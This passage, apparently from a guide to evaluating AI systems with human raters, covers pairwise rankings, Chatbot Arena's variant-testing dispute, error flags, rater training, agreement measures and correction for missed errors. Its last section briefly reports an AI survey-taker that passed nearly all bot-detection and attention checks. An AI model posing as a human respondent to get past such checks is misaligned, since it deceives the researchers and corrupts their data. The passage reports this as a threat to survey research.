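The basic formula does not account for ties. Evalica, a software package for this kind of ranking, counts a tie as half a win for each system by default. The Rao–Kupper model instead adds a threshold and treats ties as likely when two systems are close.

A single score per system also can't represent circular preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three systems the same score and predict a 50% win rate for every pair. Comparing the predictions with the actual results for each pair, as in the table above, can reveal this problem before anyone relies on the ranking.

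### Chatbot Arena and its leaderboard

The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena, which launched in May 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees outputs from two unnamed models and votes. By May 2025, it had collected more than 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025). The prompts are varied and constantly renewed, but the voters are self-selected, and no one trains them or checks that they have read both outputs.

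With so many votes, the leaderboard can separate models that people can barely tell apart. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 ± 5 points and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. All of the top ten had at least 1,492. With a 15-point gap, the first model would beat the tenth about 52% of the time. The invented candidate's 57.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 53 points.

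Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They reported that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured providers test many variants in private and release only the best one. This matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It said a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

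A rough calculation supports that estimate if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 6.3 Elo points. On average, the highest of 50 such scores is about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true value. Ties would reduce this slightly. This is far below 100 points but nearly as large as the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

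If the variants really differ, choosing the best one also produces a gain that new votes won't remove. Arena regards this as helping providers find their best model, but "best" then means best liked by Arena's voters. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also added the publicly released version to the site.

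Arena's present rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow providers to test several variants privately. If a provider releases a model that Arena tested anonymously, the model's score remains "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. A model normally needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, and must stay available for at least 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it can't stop the test and will publish the score. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models. The April 2026 version also let providers choose a system prompt, or standing instructions, for public models, but the present version doesn't mention this.

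Arena weights the votes so that models it shows more often don't gain an advantage. It also gives each model a "rank spread", the best and worst rank compatible with the confidence intervals. These changes make chance differences easier to see, but Arena's voters may still differ from a particular company's customers. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also published rankings produced by models trained on its users' preferences since July 2026. It's best to keep these separate from the human votes.

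The same selection problem can arise when a company compares its own candidates. If it tested five equally good candidates, each on a separate set of 400 prompts, the highest win rate would be about 2.6 percentage points too high on average. The company can avoid this by choosing the winner on one set of prompts and measuring its win rate on another.

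## Defining error flags and measuring their rate

The win rate of 57.5% doesn't measure how often the candidate gives a customer dangerous advice or a wrong closing time. To find out, the company first has to decide which errors to look for, then ask its raters to check each output for them.

### Building the list

The simplest way to start is to read outputs. Two people at the company read 100 of them, half from each system, and note everything they would want fixed. They use development prompts so that the 400 test prompts stay unseen. A fault that affects 2% of outputs has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100, but one that affects 0.5% has only a 39% chance. They therefore also look through customer complaints for rarer faults.

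They then group their notes into flags. "Saturday isn't in the prompt" could become a flag for invented details, "wrong closing time" a flag for contradictions of the prompt, and "we don't deliver for free" a flag for false statements. But when a few raters pilot these flags, they may all agree that "We close at 4 p.m. on Friday" is wrong and still disagree about which flag it should get. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in short texts such as weather forecasts, using five named categories and "other". The researchers reviewed 108 of these marks and judged only 49 correct. Another 17 were on real problems but had the wrong category.

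The company merges flags that its raters mix up, since an engineer can sort the flagged outputs into finer categories later. The definition of each flag also needs a near miss, a case that resembles the fault but doesn't count.

| Flag | Answer "yes" if the output... | Near miss that doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claim | states as fact something that is wrong, or that has no basis in the prompt or in public knowledge | "Let us know if another day suits you better", which promises no opening hours |
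| Missing information | leaves out something that the prompt asks for or that the reader needs in order to act | A reply without the shop's address, which the customer didn't ask for |
| Broken instruction | breaks an explicit instruction on length, format, language or content | Two very long sentences when the user asked for two |
| Unjustified refusal | declines a reasonable request, or part of one | A poor attempt at the task |
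| Dangerous advice | recommends something that could cause injury, illness or serious financial or legal trouble | A warning that describes a danger in order to prevent it |
| Private information | reveals personal details to someone who shouldn't have them | The customer's own name in a reply to that customer |
| Insulting content | insults or demeans a person or group | A curt reply |
| Other | has a fault that the user would want fixed and that no other flag covers | Wording that the rater merely dislikes |

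Eight questions at once may be too many, as Finch and colleagues found in their first pilot, so the company puts the first four flags on one screen and the rest on the next.

A rater who answers "yes" also marks the error as serious or minor. The company calls an error serious if a user who didn't notice it could lose money, waste a journey, upset a customer or come to harm, and minor otherwise. The invented Saturday opening is therefore serious, even though it is quick to delete, while a third sentence in a reply that was supposed to have two is minor.

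Raters who choose "other" have to describe the fault. If several of them describe the same fault during the pilot, the company adds a flag for it. The company doesn't add flags once the main study has begun, because nobody would have checked the earlier outputs for those faults.

### Counting outputs, claims or passages

Suppose a long answer makes 20 factual claims and two of them are wrong. If the unit is the output, the answer counts as one output with an error. If the unit is the claim, the answer has an error rate of 10%. If the unit is the passage a rater highlights as faulty, the answer has two errors, or one if both wrong claims are in the same sentence and the rater highlights the whole sentence.

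Counting the outputs that contain an error is easiest and shows how often a user would receive a flawed answer, but it treats an answer with one error the same as an answer with six. Counting the claims that are wrong is more precise, but someone has to split each answer into claims, and a system can lower its error rate by adding safe, unnecessary statements.

Marked passages show engineers where the problem is, but people draw the boundaries differently and often notice different errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between passages that people had marked in separate rounds was at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical marks. Omissions are also hard to mark because there may be nothing in the output to highlight. Kasner and colleagues advise combining passage marking with other methods for such faults.

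Longer outputs collect more flags under any count that isn't divided by length. If each claim has an independent probability e of being wrong, an output with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a probability e = 1% of being false, the chance that a response contains at least one false claim is 4.9% with five claims and 18% with twenty. The error rate e may also rise as responses get longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that when a model wrote biographies, 94.5% of its claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, the longer biography contains nearly nine times as many false claims.

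The candidate wrote the longer reply on 240 of the 400 prompts, so length alone could give it a higher flag rate. The company still reports the rate per output, because the true claims in a reply don't help a user who acts on a false one. A rate per claim would later help show whether the candidate is less accurate or just makes more claims.

### Errors that raters miss

*Human feedback is not gold standard*, a 2023 paper by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, tested flags much like these on 900 outputs. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models, along with human-written versions. Crowd workers checked them for ten faults: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting beyond the limits of a chatbot, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring format or length requirements, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction.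 A separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

Agreement beyond chance was highest for refusals, at 0.94, and lowest for factual errors, at 0.64. Factual errors are harder to identify than refusals because raters have to check the claims.

The researchers then predicted each output's rating from its flags using a Lasso regression, a statistical model that drops predictors that add little. It kept six of the ten flags. Refusals lowered the predicted rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller weights, so a system that often gets facts wrong could still earn good ratings. Each of the four dropped flags applied to fewer than 1% of outputs, so their absence doesn't show that people are indifferent to problems such as harmful content.

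Some outputs were deliberate mismatches that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the output shown alongside them more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. They also correctly flagged the mismatches more often as irrelevant and as misrepresenting the request. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatches too, which looks like a halo effect because neither kind of error depends on the prompt.

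In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write in different styles and compared the crowd workers' flags with their own careful checks of about 300 outputs. These are the rates of factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Style the model was told to use | Crowd workers' flag rate | Researchers' flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
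| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. A company that relied on the crowd workers' flags would have picked the style with the most errors. The researchers' order is uncertain, because they checked only about 60 outputs per style and knew what they were testing. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

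The study also found that checking for errors first made raters' overall scores follow the flags more closely. The invented company therefore asks for flags after the ratings and the comparison. This only partly solves the problem, because after a few prompts every rater knows what is on the checklist. Only a separate group of raters would solve it completely, and the company decides against paying for one.

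All of the models in the 2023 study are now old, but their age probably matters less than the raters' weaknesses. Newer experiments with different tasks suggest that those weaknesses persist.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether it contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of explanations with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of those with no error. Confident wording lowered the share of people reporting an error to 40.5%, from 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. The figures for wording combine flawed and sound explanations, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. The study therefore agrees with the 2023 finding but supports it less strongly than it first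 appears to.

Evaluators with relevant expertise can still miss errors. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are short tests of what a piece of code should produce. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance on a yes/no question. They were about equally confident in both judgements. Plain-English explanations didn't improve their accuracy, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation at all.

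Sometimes the problem is inattention. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing.

### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have used marked passages for years and have three main ways of turning the marks into a score. MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is the most detailed of the older methods. ESA, which *Contrastive ESA* revises, is a simpler version of MQM, and RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation) is a recent attempt to improve on both.

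| Method | What raters mark | Severity | How researchers get a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | Each faulty passage and its type of error | Usually minor or major | Add 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so lower is better |
| ESA | Each faulty passage, without a type | Minor or major | Use the score from 0 to 100 that the rater gives after marking the errors |
| RATE | Each faulty passage, with one of ten types or "other" | 1 (debatable or negligible) to 5 (critical) | Add up the severities, so lower is better. Raters also score accuracy and fluency separately |

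Suppose a translation has three errors, with RATE severities of 5, 3 and 1. Its RATE score is their sum, 9. To convert this to an MQM score, researchers count severities 4 and 5 as major errors (5 points each) and 2 and 3 as minor errors (1 point each), and ignore severity 1, which gives 5 + 1 = 6. An ESA rater might mark the same passages and give the translation 60 out of 100, but that score isn't calculated from the marks.

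ESA collects error marks but compares systems by the raters' own scores. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), the paper that introduced ESA, found that these scores worked better than scores calculated from the marks alone. Marking errors seems to be useful partly because it makes raters read closely before they score. ESA was also 32% faster than MQM, whose core version has 36 subcategories of error. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual evaluation, still used ESA in 2026. According to *In the Blind* (2026), raters marked 561,481 passages that year and classed 49% of them as major errors.

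Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) think that many such evaluations are too hasty. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (RATE), they took English–Russian translations that annotators had marked for WMT in 2024 and had two other groups mark them again.

| Raters and method | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
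| In-house raters with strong English, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The professional translators found 90% of the errors marked in the WMT annotation, while the WMT annotators found only 21% of the errors the translators marked. The 90% is inflated because the calculation counts a passage as fully covered if the other group marked nothing in it. The WMT annotators marked an average of 0.65 errors per passage, so they must have left at least a third of passages unmarked.

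*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by pooling the marks from 600 translations. It found that 62% of the WMT annotators' marks matched an expert's, but that the annotators found only 12% of the errors that experts had marked. On average, one expert found 47% of the errors that another had marked, and 65% of the severe ones, so even a careful expert's list of errors isn't complete.

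The in-house raters used the same method as the WMT annotators but marked five times as many errors, which suggests that the annotators and the time they spend matter more than the choice between ESA and RATE. But no group tried both methods, so the study can't separate these effects properly. Under RATE, the raters labeled only about 2% of errors "other", so its ten types seem to cover most of what they found.

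Raters also find more errors on a second look. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators review existing error marks. When translators reviewed their own marks, they deleted about a tenth and added 30% to 41% more. When they reviewed a colleague's, they added 55% to 59%. The team also planted false marks on words that no previous rater had objected to, and the reviewers left 13% of these unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. Most reviewers kept far fewer false marks than these averages suggest, but one kept 79%.

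A model can suggest flags before raters start, but raters may accept its mistakes without checking. In *Beyond Prompts*, a combination of three models found 60% of the errors experts had flagged and 82% of the severe ones, more than another expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost. A company that gives raters such suggestions should include some deliberately false ones to see who accepts them.

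A flag rate therefore depends on who checks the outputs and how carefully. If the invented company replaced hurried raters with patient experts between two releases, its flag rate could rise severalfold even if the assistant had not changed. The company can reasonably compare the candidate with the baseline because the same people checked both sets of outputs under the same conditions.

### The company's flag results

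The company counts an output as having a serious error if at least two of its three raters gave it the same flag and called the error serious. In this invented example, the candidate has 14 such outputs out of 400 (3.5%) and the baseline has 10 (2.5%).

The two-of-three rule mainly guards against false alarms. Suppose each rater independently catches 57% of serious errors and wrongly flags 6% of clean outputs. Requiring two raters to agree catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of clean outputs. Accepting any single rater's flag would catch 92% of the errors but wrongly flag 17% of clean outputs, and those false alarms would far outnumber the real errors. Real raters tend to miss the same errors and raise the same false alarms, so combining them helps less than in this example.

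For rates near zero, the usual "plus or minus" interval works badly. With no flags at all, it would run from 0% to 0%, as if the company were certain that the system never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of outputs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 2.1% to 5.8% for the candidate and 1.4% to 4.5% for the baseline. The intervals overlap a lot, but comparing them ignores that both systems answered the same prompts. A table that pairs the two systems' results on each prompt uses that information.

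| | Baseline has a serious error | Baseline doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate has a serious error | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Candidate doesn't | 7 | 379 | 386 |
| Total | 10 | 390 | 400 |

Prompts on which both systems failed, or neither did, don't show which system fails more often. That leaves 18 prompts, and the candidate alone failed on 11 of them. If the two systems were equally likely to be the one that failed, each of these prompts would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.48. This probability is the p-value from the exact version of McNemar's test, and it means that a difference this size would not be unusual between equally reliable systems. For p to fall below 0.05, the split would have had to be at least 14 to 4.

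This doesn't show that the candidate is as safe as the baseline. The difference is 1 percentage point, with an approximate interval from 1.1 points fewer serious errors to 3.1 points more. At the top of that range, the candidate would have more than twice the baseline's observed rate. Showing that a rate is low enough takes many more prompts. Meanwhile, reading all 14 outputs is worthwhile because one piece of dangerous medical advice may matter more to the company than ten errors that each send someone to the shop for nothing.

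### Correcting for missed errors and false alarms

The observed rate mixes real errors with false alarms and leaves out the errors that raters missed. If t is the true rate, c is the share of real errors that raters catch and f is the share of clean outputs that they wrongly flag, then

observed rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (observed rate − f) / (c − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for model judges, but it also works for human raters.

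Suppose the company's procedure catches 60% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of clean outputs. The candidate's true rate is then (3.5% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or about 4.2%, which means about 17 of the 400 outputs contain a serious error. The raters caught 10 of these and missed 7. They also flagged 4 clean outputs, which partly offset the misses and brought the observed count to 14.

The result is sensitive to the two assumed rates.

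| Share of errors caught | Share of clean outputs wrongly flagged | Candidate's corrected rate | Baseline's corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 1% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 0% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 2% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

When errors are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate matters a great deal, because nearly all the outputs are clean and any of them could be wrongly flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme example. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all the flags are false.

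To estimate these rates, the company needs outputs whose errors it knows about. It can plant serious errors in extra outputs and count how many the raters catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. It also needs many outputs that experts have checked and found clean. With 100 of these and one false alarm, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. The top of that range is higher than the candidate's observed flag rate, so the company couldn't rule out that all 14 of the candidate's flags were false alarms.

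Applying the correction to the ends of the Wilson interval would give a range of 1.9% to 8.1% for the candidate, even if the 60% and 1% were exactly right. Uncertainty about those two rates widens the range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a practical way to include this uncertainty. The researchers recalculated their corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the two rates, and took the middle 95% of the results.

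When two systems are compared, raters may catch a different share of each system's errors. If the candidate sounds more confident, raters might catch 50% of its serious errors and 70% of the baseline's. With a 1% false alarm rate for both, the corrected error rates would be 5.1% and 2.2%, and the gap would be nearly three points instead of one. The company should therefore plant errors in both systems' outputs and estimate the raters' catch and false alarm rates separately for each system.

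Correcting each condition separately can leave the difference between them too uncertain to be informative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two conditions of an experiment, and the interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. More checked examples would have narrowed it, but the correction would still have depended on the scorer making errors at the same rates on the checked examples as on the rest. The invented company can't be sure of that either, so it reports the observed 3.5% and 2.5% as its main results and gives the corrected rates alongside as a rough guide to what its raters missed.

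## Recruiting, training and checking the raters

The quality ratings, the win rate and the share of errors caught depend on who the company's raters are and how the company trains them. Mistakes in the ratings and win rate are harder to spot than mistakes in error flagging, because there is often no correct answer to compare them with.

### Who should judge what

The best judges of preference are people who might use the assistant. For example, a shopkeeper knows which reply they would send to a customer, while a professional editor might pick a more polished one that shopkeepers wouldn't use.

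Users can't always judge correctness, because they often ask an assistant about things they don't know. A user who asks about a drug dose probably can't tell whether the answer is right. The company therefore has three qualified people answer the error flags for prompts about medicine, law or tax, while ordinary users rate and compare all the outputs. Experts can disagree too, as GDPval's did in more than a quarter of cases.

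When a judgment depends on people's values, such as whether a joke is insulting, the raters should include the groups most likely to disagree. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person talked to two unnamed models at once and chose between them. Preferences varied most with age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second of 28 models among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

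All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a later report on the same project, found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judged. These results are compatible because a slight tendency shared by thousands of people can move a model several places in a close ranking. A varied pool still makes the overall result more representative.

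Groups also differ in how often they call a tie. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, people aged 18 to 34 called a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and those aged 55 and over in 12.5%. DesignRush's *AI Agents Fail 1 in 3 Tests. Human Feedback Needs Better Design* reports a similar gap in figures from the annotation company Hugo, with 16.6% ties among raters with master's degrees and 19.8% among those with bachelor's degrees. Such gaps barely change the win rate if ties count as half a win. If the other votes split 60–40 in both of Petrova's age groups, the win rate would be 59.0% among the younger people and 58.8% among the older ones.

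The question affects the number of ties far more than the raters do. Participants in the Prolific study called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on "trust, ethics and safety". With 65% ties, the same 60–40 split gives a win rate of only 53.5%. A company with too many ties should probably review its question before looking for more decisive raters.

### Training raters until they understand the task

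Two OpenAI studies show how much training can help. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sent raters at Scale AI written instructions and about 100 examples, then had them choose the best of four texts. The model trained on these choices mostly copied whole sentences from the text it was meant to summarise. Raters liked its summaries, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate.

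In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters. Before writing the instructions, they compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. New raters did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered questions in a chat room and held video calls about disagreements.

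| Study and task | Agreement expected by chance | Between two researchers | Between a researcher and a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four summaries | 25% | About 60% | 46% |
| 2020, better of two summaries | 50% | 73% | 77% |

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between researchers was almost the same in both studies, at 0.47 and 0.46. Agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.28 to 0.54. The 2020 figures for both kinds of agreement leave out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which raises them somewhat.

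Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own standards, so it made sense to keep raters who shared those standards. A company that wants to know what its users prefer shouldn't select raters this way, because it would be measuring its own taste. It can still screen raters on questions with a clear answer, such as whether a reply contradicts a closing time given in the prompt.

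The invented company's screening task has ten such questions. Raters who pass then train on 20 outputs and see the company's answer and reasons after each one. Several of these outputs are borderline between a 3 and a 4. The raters then do a calibration round, which works like the pilot of the rating scale but includes every rater. The company fixes any unclear guidance before anyone sees a test prompt.

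Paying raters by the hour, including for training, is better than paying per item, which rewards skimming. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers, lists unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems. All three are likely to worsen the data as well as the job.

The company gives each rater a random mix of prompts and rotates who judges alongside whom. Otherwise one lenient rater could judge the answers to most of the complaints and make both systems look good at handling them. Sessions are short because tired raters make more mistakes.

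### Hidden checks and the rule for excluding raters

Once the study begins, some of the items are hidden checks, which are outputs with either an obvious fault or no fault. Suppose a careful rater gets each check right 95% of the time and someone guessing gets it right half the time. If the company excludes anyone who gets fewer than 7 of 10 right, it will exclude 83% of guessers and about one careful rater in a thousand. With 20 checks and a minimum of 15, it will exclude 98% of guessers and even fewer careful raters.

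Excluding raters who miss too many checks works only if the checks are easy. If careful raters got each check right 80% of the time, the rule for 10 checks would exclude 12% of these raters, and the rule for 20 would exclude 20%.

Rating too quickly is another warning sign. A prompt and two replies that total 360 words take about a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute. A rater who typically decides in under 20 seconds can't have read them properly.

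Before the study starts, the company writes a rule to exclude any rater who gets fewer than 15 of 20 checks right or whose median time is below 20 seconds per pair. If it wrote the rule afterwards, someone could find a reason to remove the raters who disliked the candidate. A new rater redoes all of an excluded rater's prompts, and the company reports the results with and without the exclusions.

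Disagreeing with other raters isn't a reason to exclude someone. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding raters who agreed less with others did not help when they trained a model to predict people's choices. Training benefits from more data, so exclusions might help more in an evaluation, though they would also remove raters with unusual but reasonable views.

The same team drew 10–20% of raters' questions from a shared pool so that it could measure agreement throughout the project. To check for drift, it also had raters compare summaries from the same model with human-written ones in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant.

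### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose two raters check the same 400 outputs for a rare fault. Each flags 10, and they have 4 flags in common.

| | Second rater flags it | Second rater doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags it | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First rater doesn't | 6 | 384 | 390 |
| Total | 10 | 390 | 400 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the two raters gave the same answer. Both flagged 4 of the 400 outputs and neither flagged 384, so they agreed on (4 + 384) / 400 = 97%. This is only about 2 percentage points above chance, since two raters who each flagged 10 outputs at random would agree about 95% of the time because nearly all their answers would be "no".

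Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater flags 2.5% of outputs, so chance agreement is 0.025² + 0.975² = 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), which is 0.38 when calculated from the unrounded values.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The raters disagreed on 3% of outputs, while two of their 800 answers drawn at random would differ 4.9% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 3/4.9, or 0.39. This is nearly the same as kappa here, but alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing judgements and with ordered scales, where it can treat a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

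Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters guess only on some hard items, so chance agreement is low when one answer is very common. With two possible answers and an average flag rate of π, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), which is 4.9% here. AC1 is therefore (0.970 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.049) = 0.97.

Agreement on flagged outputs alone is also useful to check. When one rater flagged an output, the other flagged it too in 4 cases out of 10, or 40%.

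Now suppose the fault is common. Each rater flags 200 of the 400 outputs, and they again disagree on 12.

| Measure | Rare fault | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on flagged outputs | 40% | 97% |

Researchers often treat about 0.7 as the minimum for acceptable agreement. For the rare fault, the same judgements score below that on kappa but well above it on AC1. The kappa is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7, because it depends on few flags. How much agreement a study needs depends on how it will use the judgements. Timeline-Bench had an alpha of only 0.10 for single judgements, but its averages for each agent were fairly dependable.

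A fixed cut-off for agreement can also lead researchers to make the question worse in order to reach it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a team that classified violence on television. The team wrote very detailed rules to get high agreement, and as a result put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

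Percent agreement is easy to understand and does no harm when reported next to a measure that corrects for chance, so Kraus and Kroll's advice never to use it seems too strict. For a rare flag, though, the four counts in the first table are more useful than any single number.

### What disagreement does to a win rate

In a simple model of comparisons without ties, each prompt has a shared judgement about which output is better, and each rater independently follows it with probability q. Two raters agree if both follow it or both depart from it:

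agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies that each rater follows the shared judgement with probability q = 0.84. If the candidate were better on every prompt, its win rate would therefore be only 84% with one rater per prompt. With a majority vote of three raters, it would be q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 93%.

For a candidate that is better on only some prompts, the observed win rate is

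50% + (2q − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

With q = 0.84, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 56.7% with one rater. Taking the majority vote of three raters raises the probability from 0.84 to 0.93, so the same win rate would appear as 58.6%. This kind of disagreement pulls the result towards 50%, so it can hide a real difference but can't make the worse system look better.

The summarisation study provides a check on the model. Its raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and its researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given these figures, the model predicts that a single rater would agree with a researcher 72% of the time, and that the majority vote of three raters would do so 79% of the time. The actual figures were 72% and 77%. Adding the second and third raters probably helped less than predicted because raters tend to get the same difficult comparisons wrong.

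The model also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, slightly above the model's maximum of 84%, presumably because raters agree more when one output is obviously worse.

### Carelessness and real differences of view

The bigger problem with the model is its assumption that any rater who departs from the shared judgement has made a mistake. Suppose instead that 84% of users really prefer the candidate's short replies and 16% prefer the baseline's longer ones. Two raters drawn from these users would also agree about 73% of the time, but the correct win rate would now be 84%, and the majority vote's 93% would overstate it. With 15 raters per prompt, the majority would favour the candidate almost every time, so the results would no longer reflect the 16% who prefer the baseline.

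The agreement figure doesn't distinguish careless raters from raters with settled preferences, so the company needs other evidence. It can show raters some pairs again, because careless raters often contradict themselves and people with a settled preference mostly don't. Hidden checks also help, since a rater who prefers long replies will still notice an error such as a wrong closing time.

Two of the researchers in the summarisation study agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest without discussion, but about 95% of the time after discussing them. They could therefore resolve much of their disagreement, perhaps because one of them had missed a detail. Some of the rise may be due to one researcher being more persuasive, so raters should record their own judgements before they talk.

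Kraus and Kroll suggest treating disagreement as noise when the question has one observable answer, and as information when the answer depends on people's experiences and beliefs. The company therefore uses the majority vote to decide whether an output breaks instructions or makes false claims. For insulting content, it reports the share of raters who flagged the output. If 40% of people find a joke insulting, a majority vote of three raters will clear it 65% of the time, and the result won't show that many customers would be offended.

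Many questions fall in between. The company uses the majority vote for its overall win rate because it wants one verdict per prompt, but it also publishes the individual votes. If one group of users consistently prefers the baseline, the company may want to offer them a setting for it.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also pass the hidden checks by giving the work to a chatbot. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to catch machines.

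How often crowd workers use language models for their tasks is less clear. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimated from experiments in 2023 that about a third of 161 Prolific workers had used one to summarise scientific abstracts. The platform seems to make a large difference. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* cites a 2025 comparison by Celeb and colleagues in which most responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk showed signs of AI, while data from Prolific was similar in quality to data from a laboratory.

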